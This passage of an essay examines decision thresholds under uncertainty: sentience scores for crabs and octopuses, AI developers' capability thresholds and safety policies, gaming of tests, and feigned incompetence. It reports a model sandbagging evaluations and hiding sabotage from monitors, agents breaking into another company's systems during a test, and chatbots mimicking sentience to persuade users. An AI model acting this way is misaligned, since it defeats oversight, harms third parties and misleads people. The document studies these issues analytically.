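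A government could defend this by arguing that applying ordinary cruelty law to flies could affect pest control, farming and a great deal of laboratory research, so F, the loss from protecting them needlessly, might be enormous. This is a reason to keep flies out of the Animal Welfare Act, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of the 2022 Act, which would mainly require officials and a committee to spend time considering them. A government that takes the threshold of five seriously should either add these two orders to the 2022 Act or explain why the threshold applies only to animals that people eat.

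### How the cephalopod scores changed

The five reviewers have since reassessed cephalopods, in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | 6 |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | 6 |
| Squid | 4 | 5 |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 1 |

The octopuses' lost point shows that a high total can depend on one experiment. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected small octopuses with acetic acid and confined them in a chamber they had previously liked, and afterward they avoided it. When injured octopuses received lidocaine, a local anesthetic, in a different chamber, they came to prefer that chamber. The 2021 review treated this as high-confidence evidence for criterion 8. But no group received acid followed by a harmless saline injection in the second chamber, so their preference for that chamber may not show that they valued pain relief. An earlier manuscript of the update, Schnell,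 Browning and colleagues' *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, lowered the rating to medium for this reason. The experiment was also small, with only seven or eight animals in each group. In 2021 the reviewers had seen no urgent need for more research on animals that met seven criteria, although octopuses reached seven only because of this study.

Cuttlefish and squid met the firm threshold of five criteria only after Parliament had protected them. A law limited to groups that met it would have excluded them in 2021 and needed changing by 2026. This supports the decision not to penalize them for missing research, but it is not an independent check, because the same people did both assessments and revised some of their definitions in between. The label for meeting five criteria also changed, from "strong" evidence in 2021 to "substantial" for squid in the published update.

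### From "regarded as sentient" to "confirmed"

Public accounts of the 2021 review soon became more definite than the review itself. The university that published it announced "strong scientific evidence" of sentience in octopuses, crabs and lobsters (LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021)), although the evidence for lobsters had not reached the review's "strong" grade. Natalie Harney's article for the animal charity Naturewatch was headed *Major study confirms animal sentience in lobsters, crabs and octopuses*.

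The animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, went further, saying that "the science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain", as quoted in a notice about the *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. Molluscs include snails and oysters, which the reviewers had not assessed.

By 2025 some people were treating the law itself as evidence of sentience. Crustacean Compassion's press release *Campaigners celebrate animal welfare win to ban boiling crabs and lobsters alive* (2025) said decapods were "recognised as sentient in 2022, meaning they can feel pain". Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) said a report had argued that these animals feel pain "as mammals do". Restaurant Online's headline said live boiling had been "ruled" unlawful, when the government had only promised guidance. A-LAW's *The legal protection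 of sentient invertebrates* (2024), a commentary from an association of animal lawyers, was more careful, specifying that the 2022 Act recognizes the animals as sentient for the purposes of that legislation.

The reviewers' later article, *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, describes the evidence as complex and incomplete, and notes that scientists still disagree about it. The reviewers never claimed to have proved that these animals are sentient. Birch thinks an adviser can be open about uncertainty and still recommend specific action, and that this openness gives the reports their authority.

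Unlike belief, acceptance is limited to a purpose. A legislature can accept that crabs are sentient when it sets up a committee, and then ask for more evidence before it restricts a fishery. Someone who believes that scientists have confirmed crabs are sentient will see no reason to ask for more evidence. They may also conclude that animals missing from the Act, such as flies, have been tested and found to feel nothing.

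Overstatement also makes the law easier to attack. If a government said the science was clear and a new experiment then cast doubt on pain in lobsters, the government would look mistaken. If it had instead justified the rule by saying that there was a serious chance of pain and that stunning was cheap, it could lower its estimate and might still have good reason to keep the rule.

Public opinion on boiling crabs and lobsters alive may depend on whether they feel pain, which is still unsettled. In a YouGov poll reported by Restaurant Online, almost 80 percent of people thought the practice unacceptable "if they experience pain". The poll doesn't show how many would object if they thought pain was possible but unproved. Campaigners who announce that science has confirmed the pain are deciding for the public whether the possibility is enough.

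### What would settle where the bar belongs

Researchers could start by checking whether the scores depend on who assigns them. Several teams could rate the same studies without seeing each other's results, as the physicians did with videotaped patients. If one team gave clawed lobsters three criteria and another gave them five, the choice of team would matter more than lowering the threshold from five to four.

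A panel that includes skeptics such as Key could then estimate the probability of sentience for different combinations of criteria. Their answers would show whether people who know the evidence assign a probability of about 10 percent or about 60 percent to an animal that meets five criteria, and how much that depends on which five. Checking the accuracy of these estimates would be harder, and would require comparisons with things that almost everyone agrees feel nothing.

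New experiments could fill the gaps in the evidence on lobsters, especially on trade-offs, wound-guarding and whether lobsters value painkillers. The painkiller experiments should include the control group missing from the octopus study. Researchers and Defra would need to agree beforehand how many well-designed experiments with negative results count as failing a criterion, because otherwise the results could only raise the score.

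Defra would also need to know what each measure costs, such as stunning a crab on a small boat and in a restaurant kitchen. A threshold of five criteria may be too strict for a duty to consider an animal's welfare and too lenient for closing a fishery. How much cost to accept for a given chance of preventing pain is a political choice, but a better poll could inform it. Pollsters could tell one group that lobsters have a 10 percent chance of feeling pain, another 30 percent and a third 60 percent, and ask each group whether restaurants should have to stun lobsters.

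## Can a threshold decide when results are unclear? AI capability thresholds

AI developers have less time for testing than researchers who study crabs. A crab's nervous system will be much the same when researchers test it again, but a developer may have a stronger model ready before a long experiment on the current one ends. Developers often have to decide what safeguards a model needs while the results are still unclear.

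### From a feared attack to a required safeguard

A developer that uses a capability threshold starts with a *threat model*, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. In one of Anthropic's threat models, people with an ordinary scientific education use a model to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. The developer then defines the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Evaluators test the model, and someone judges from the results whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.

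OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two threshold levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

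A capability threshold is more like Britain's offence of driving while unfit than its drink-drive limit, because no laboratory test directly measures what people could do with a model in the real world.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was more like the alcohol limit because it relied on tests chosen in advance. It called for a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In Kaplow's terms, it exchanged a rule for a standard. Anthropic said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be. If the evidence was too inconclusive to make the affirmative case, the model would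 need the stronger safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 if a model had reached the relevant threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

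Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but warned that models might need them soon. When it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections without having determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4. If Anthropic later concluded that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, it might remove or adjust the protections.

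The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read requests and replies and block a narrow class of information about weapons. They require some extra computing and occasionally block legitimate questions. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are so large that a thief would need time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

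Anthropic described the decision as proactive, and noted that its policy let it apply a higher standard even when it wasn't sure a model needed one. But if it had not established that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, the policy's wording seems to have required the higher standard. The policy didn't require anyone to show that the model was dangerous, so a toxicologist whose harmless question the classifiers blocked could not object that nobody had done so.

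### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's models went from 27 percent success on hacking exercises in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company was by then planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cybersecurity.

On August 7, 2026, it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

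- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra met either condition. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, added protection for its weights, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

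Further testing took about three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that the model met the Critical threshold.

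OpenAI released Astra two days later. By then the company had been strengthening its safeguards since early August, when it only suspected that the model was at the Critical level. At first it let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a remaining weakness. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes hide sabotage. In ordinary tests, Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol had.

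### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

Evaluators can conclude that a model has reached a threshold, that it hasn't, or that they can't tell. A decision rule has to cover the third case. If the rule requires safeguards only after someone shows that the model has reached the threshold, a developer with unclear results doesn't have to add them. The developer does have to add them if the rule requires safeguards unless someone shows that the model is below the threshold.

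Suppose analysts treat a claim as shown when they are 95 percent sure of it. Under the first rule, they add safeguards only if the probability that the model is dangerous is at least 95 percent. By the cost formula, this makes sense if adding needless safeguards is 19 times as bad as leaving a dangerous model without them. Under the second rule, they add safeguards whenever the probability is above 5 percent, which makes sense if leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 19 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. A model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous would get safeguards under the second rule but not the first. English mental capacity law resolves doubt in favor of leaving the patient alone, because overriding a capable adult is a serious wrong. Adding classifiers to a model wrongs hardly anyone, so it is reasonable to resolve doubt about a model in favor of safeguards.

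This works less well than it might, because the developer also judges whether it has met its own burden. Anthropic only had to convince itself that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, whereas doctors who think a patient lacks capacity may have to convince a court.

This kind of rule also depends on tests that can rule danger out. Without them, every new model triggers the safeguards, which become a standing requirement. A company can accept that when the safeguard is a classifier. But if the safeguard would take years to build, the company would have to stop work on every new model, including any harmless ones, which would make F, the loss from a false positive, much larger.

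### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

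Likelihood ratios show how a test can stop being useful in this way. Suppose the pass rate on a biology quiz is 99 percent for models that could help a weapon-maker and 80 percent for models that could not. If the estimated chance that a model is dangerous is 20 percent before the quiz, failing lowers it to about 1 percent, which is a good reason to rule out the danger. Passing raises it only to about 24 percent. The quiz is useful as long as some models fail it, but it adds almost no information once they all pass.

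Anthropic had similar trouble with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

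Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work anyway, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible because deciding whether one model is clearly more capable than another takes some judgment, but much less than deciding whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic won't promise to meet them alone. They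 include security strong enough to stop most thefts of model weights by states.

In place of many of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a *risk report* every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals that it doesn't treat as binding but publicly grades itself on.

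Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

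The zone of ambiguity only partly explains this change. Anthropic had been just as unsure about Opus 4, and its rule worked because the company had agreed beforehand to act even when unsure and could afford the safeguards. Ambiguity matters more when a company wants to persuade others. A rival that never accepted the rule has no reason to spend money on safeguards just because Anthropic can't rule out a capability. A company will also want much better evidence before it acts if the next safeguard would mean stopping work.

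Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they describe three options. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and fallen behind if it ever had to honor it. It could have kept the commitment but used an escape clause about competitors, which would have tempted it to describe the added risk as small. Or it could drop the commitment and say why, which is the option they prefer. They also report Anthropic's view that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since the declaration could force it to pause.

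Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. By pausing, the company would have shown the world that it took the danger seriously. People will not react the same way to a report in which it admits the risk is high and justifies the release anyway. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could at least have committed to a minimum level of safety spending, or to getting the board's approval before releasing very capable models.

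They also point out that the starting position has changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals adopt strong ones or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, but it expects to often lack that information. In those cases, Anthropic would have kept the stronger safeguards under the old policy but does not adopt them under the new one.

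### Was it ever a commitment?

A *commitment device* is an arrangement that makes it harder to change one's mind later. Critics of version 3.0 charge that Anthropic weakened one just as it was starting to matter. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed if-then commitments, led the rewrite. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he expected people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key parts if other developers did not make similar promises. A critic replied in the post's discussion that nearly every Anthropic employee they had talked to about the policy had presented it as an explicit commitment, though Karnofsky had not.

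Both accounts can be true, because the written policy left a way out and many people heard a firmer promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old system as a "binary trigger" that would stop training unless the company could be certain of safety, which is stricter than the "acceptable" risk in version 2.2. The firmer reading still matters because a voluntary policy has little to enforce it except what people expect of the company. If employees encouraged that reading, dropping it lost Anthropic some of the trust that its next promise will depend on.

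The critics' best evidence is the timing. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is better than breaking a promise after reaching them. But it had just said it was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4, and version 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. The single threshold that replaced it was one step higher, roughly the old AI R&D-5.

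### The research threshold, from April to November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it confirmed that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for automating AI research was the hardest part of the policy to word.

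Under version 3.4, a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, or a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²).

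The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording left open. If other sources of progress slowed, a year without AI's help might bring only a threefold gain, and AI's help might restore it to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, but the overall pace would be no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as meeting the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself ever faster. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

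Outside reviewers also found the threshold difficult to apply. METR, the nonprofit that helped develop if-then commitments, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic published a second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic wrote in that report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The reviewers also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant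 researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to have reached the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, because one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. A benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so waiting for observed results delays any response. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept confidential.

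Crossing this threshold has fairly modest consequences under version 3.4. If Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report on models this capable, at least one outside expert must review the full version. Anthropic also plans to do ambitious security research and keep complete records of its critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It must delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the policy in force until February, a comparable finding would have committed Anthropic to much stronger safeguards or a pause, unless it used the escape clause.

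### Other companies and the law

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines *critical capability levels* and uses early-warning tests to look for signs that a model is approaching one. A model that passes these tests triggers a response plan before anyone has decided that it has reached the critical level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This kind of buffer serves the same purpose as "cannot rule out", but someone has to choose its size beforehand, which Anthropic gave up trying to do in 2024.

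In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI also promised to revise its framework so that the safeguards would cover training as well as deployment and better match the capabilities of future models.

Several laws now require frameworks like these, but they leave developers to choose the thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards. A developer must follow its framework but may change it, provided it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

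The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also allow a safety margin and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The safety margin makes the code resemble a "cannot rule out" rule, although companies decide how wide the margin is.

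Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. Regulators may therefore never be able to enforce a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Did the thresholds change what companies did?

Anthropic says its policy led it to build better classifiers, because it needed them to meet ASL-3. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks. Astra's safeguards required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring of training and evaluations used about 20 percent as much as the work it monitored.

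It is harder to show that the thresholds caused any of this. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In its August 18 account, it attributed the slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company without thresholds might also have paused after that incident. The requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools is better evidence, because OpenAI added it after determining that the model might be at the Critical level.

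A company can also act on a threshold and then fail to keep the safeguard running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and Anthropic then revised its earlier risk assessment for the worse. The decision rule had worked as intended, but a large group of people could use the models without the protection it called for.

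The public goals have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. This suggests that a nonbinding goal can be useful, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success.

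Comparing companies could help show whether thresholds affect what developers do. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks but Anthropic's policy has none, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If thresholds do affect developers, we should see OpenAI restrict models with dangerous hacking skills earlier in their development than Anthropic does, after allowing for differences in the models and for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

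Better evidence would come from the companies' own plans. Before each evaluation, a developer could tell an outside auditor its intended release date, its planned safeguards and what it would do if no threshold applied. The auditor could then compare these plans with what the developer did after the threshold determination. If the developer released all of a dozen models on schedule with the safeguards it had already planned, the thresholds probably made little difference. They probably did affect its decisions if it delayed profitable models when results were unclear and no incident or law explained the delays.

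## Does the test survive when someone gains from the result?

When a test triggers action, the person tested, the sponsor who runs or pays for the test, and the institution that must act on it can each distort the result, and each may gain from doing so. A defendant may avoid a trial by seeming too confused to follow it. A prosecutor who pays an expert to examine him would rather hear that he is pretending, and a state that must find a hospital bed for every incompetent defendant saves money if fewer defendants are found incompetent. An AI company often fills all of these roles, because it owns the model, tests it and applies the rule. If a bad result would force it to delay a profitable model, it has a reason to want a different one.

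*Gaming* means changing a test result without changing the underlying fact. A driver who drinks one beer instead of four lowers his breath reading, but he isn't gaming the test because he also makes himself safer, which is the purpose of the law. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that computer scientists first studied people who fake their results, and only later people who might respond to a test by improving.

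### A pass mark that everyone can see

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, who can then alter their own features at a cost. The institution wants to accept those who qualified before they altered anything.

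Suppose that people with a true score of 60 or more qualify for some benefit, and the institution sets the pass mark at 60. Passing is worth 10 to each person, and each faked point costs 1. Someone with a true score of x below 60 will fake the missing points if

60 − x ≤ 10, which means x ≥ 50.

Everyone at 50 or above therefore passes, including people in the fifties who don't qualify. (Someone at exactly 50 only breaks even by faking, and the example assumes that they do it.) If the institution raises the pass mark to 70, people fake up to 10 points to reach it, so everyone at 60 or above passes and the rule again accepts exactly the people who qualify. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, the institution can do no better than a pass mark shifted this way.

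But a person with a true score of 65, who used to pass without faking, now has to fake five points or fail. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* as the average cost of passing for qualified people. If qualified people are spread evenly between 60 and 100, a quarter of them fall below the new mark and need five points on average, so the burden is 1.25. For a group whose cost is 2 per faked point, it is 2.5. Members of that group will fake at most five points, so those with true scores from 60 to 64 fail, although they qualify.

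Milli and colleagues proved that an institution can't make its decisions more accurate in this way without raising the burden. They recommend considering marks between the two extremes. A mark of 65 would reduce the burden to about 0.3 for people who spend 1 per point, but would also admit unqualified people with scores from 55 to 59.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark as the origin of *Goodhart's law*. People usually say more simply that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

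The model also estimates how much damage to expect. People will fake up to as many points as the value of passing divided by the effort of faking each point, which is 10 in the example. If each point took five times as much effort to fake, only people within two points of the mark would bother. If faking took no effort, everyone would pass wherever the mark was set. An institution can therefore protect a test by measuring things that are hard to fake, or by making less depend on passing.

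In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a rule's accuracy fell from 81 percent to about 54 percent once the people it judged could respond to it. Tossing a coin would have scored 50 percent. A rule that anticipated their responses reached about 80 percent, but its designers knew how hard faking was, which an institution usually has to guess.

### Defendants who pretend to be incompetent

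Inability is much easier to fake than ability, because anyone can give a wrong answer on purpose. A patient who wants to keep her right to refuse surgery can't pretend for long to understand an operation that confuses her. A rule that rewards failure is therefore easier to cheat. American criminal courts apply such a rule when they decide whether a defendant is competent to stand trial. He must be able to understand the proceedings and help his lawyer. If he can't, he may escape prosecution for a time and wait in a hospital instead of a jail.

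Danzer and Wasser (2021), in *A Literature Analysis of the Inventory of Legal Knowledge*, report estimates that defendants feign in 10 to 50 percent of competency cases. The most common estimate is 20 percent, and for murder cases it is 37 percent. Experts are poor at detecting feigning unaided. According to *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation*, professionals trying to detect lies are right about 54 percent of the time.

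Psychologists therefore use a second test to check whether the defendant is making an honest effort on the first. The Inventory of Legal Knowledge consists of 61 true-or-false statements about courts, which an examiner reads aloud. Someone who knew nothing and guessed would get about 30 right, and would score below 24 only about 4 percent of the time. A defendant who scores 15 almost certainly knows many of the correct answers and is deliberately giving wrong ones.

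Several studies found that nobody who answered honestly scored below 24. But a rule based on that score missed between 18 and 43 percent of the people who were feigning, and the test's own manual implies that it misses about half. The standard cut-off of 47 catches more of them but also flags some honest people. In the early research, genuinely incompetent defendants averaged 40.6, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If their scores followed a bell curve, more than three-quarters of them would score below 47 and be classed as feigning. A later study of real defendants found a false positive rate of only 14 percent, but 32 adults with intellectual disabilities averaged 34, well below the cut-off.

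Some researchers would replace the single cut-off with an indeterminate range from 31 to 49, in which the examiner has to look for other evidence. This seems right, because a court that wrongly decides a defendant is faking may try a man who can't follow his own trial, while missing a faker delays a prosecution and takes up a hospital bed.

Other validity tests have similar limits. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites averages for well-researched tests, which catch 69 percent of people whose performance is invalid and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. At those rates, the chance that someone who fails is faking depends on how common faking is. If 20 percent of defendants feign, about 63 percent of those who fail the test are feigning. In murder cases, at a feigning rate of 37 percent, the figure is about 80 percent. In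 an ordinary clinic where 8 percent of patients perform invalidly, only about 38 percent of those who fail did so, and the rest were doing their best. Specialists strongly discourage using these tests on people with dementia or intellectual disability, because too many of them fail despite trying their best.

Even these error rates may not hold in court. Researchers often measure them by asking healthy volunteers to fake mental illness. In *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*, De Marchi and Balboni (2018) point out that the tests frequently perform differently with real defendants, some of whom are genuinely ill. A defendant facing a life sentence also has more reason to prepare than a student earning course credit.

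A defendant who scores extremely low on a competence test may be feigning. Palo Alto University's *High Base Rate of Feigning Detected Among Defendants Committed for Competency Restoration* describes research at a state hospital in which patients confirmed as feigning had much lower competence scores than the others, and concludes that an extremely low score should raise suspicion. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this problem. If the errors in a measure produce extreme values more often than the thing it measures does, the measure and that thing can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. Institutions that act first on the most extreme results may therefore be relying on their weakest evidence.

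The patients in the hospital study had already convinced a court that they were incompetent. The researchers still suspected feigning about as often as examiners do before trial, and thought poor pretrial evaluations were probably the reason.

### Why the same behavior means less in a chatbot

A test can also lose its value when nobody is trying to cheat. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was reading the questioner's face and posture. His owner sincerely believed the ability was real. Hans had learned which responses earned approval, and these happened to match the right answers.

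Language models raise a similar difficulty for tests of sentience. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that its model LaMDA might have feelings. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* uses the case to introduce what the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the *gaming problem*. In an essay excerpted by YFile (2023), they define gaming as a non-sentient system's use of human-generated training data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people that it is sentient. The system doesn't have to intend any deception. In another passage, quoted by LSE (2023), they add that persuading users of its sentience could serve many objectives a system might have, even if it felt nothing. For example, a company might train a chatbot to keep people talking, and people may talk longer to something they think has feelings.

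Likelihood ratios show why this matters less for crabs. Suppose that 60 percent of animals that feel pain tend their wounds flexibly, as do 20 percent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing a crab do this would raise a 10 percent probability that it feels pain to 25 percent. Now suppose that a chatbot with feelings would describe its pain convincingly 99 percent of the time when asked, and one without feelings 98 percent of the time, because both had learned from millions of human descriptions. The ratio is about 1.01, so a convincing description would raise a 10 percent probability that the chatbot has feelings to 10.1 percent.

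The crab's behavior is more informative than a chatbot's because the crab has no human model to copy. Animal behavior can also mislead, as when some plovers feign a broken wing to lure predators away from their nests, and a researcher who counted this as guarding an injury would be wrong. But no crab has learned what scientists look for, whereas a chatbot's training text probably includes the scientists' own lists of indicators. If a researcher asked a chatbot to choose between points in a game and a penalty described as painful, it might make the sort of trade-off that counts as evidence of pain in a crab, simply because people in stories do.

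A sentient system that had learned from the same text as a chatbot would probably use the same words, so a chatbot's words are poor evidence for or against sentience. Collecting more of them doesn't help much. Danaher would expose a pretender by watching more of its behavior, which works when a friend faking an injury forgets to limp, but a model that has learned the whole pattern of how people talk about pain may never make that kind of mistake.

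The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test meant to rule out imitation. Examiners would keep an AI system from learning anything about consciousness, then ask it about ideas that come easily to beings with inner experience, such as surviving the death of one's body or swapping bodies. If the system grasped these ideas without having encountered them, imitation would be a poor explanation. The likelihood ratio for a pass could be high, because one would expect few systems without experience to pass.

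The test would be very hard to carry out with a language model. Removing philosophy from the training text would not be enough, since novels, diaries and complaints about toothache also describe experience. A model trained without any of these might not learn enough language to take the test. Failing would also prove little, since a crab would fail whether or not it had experiences.

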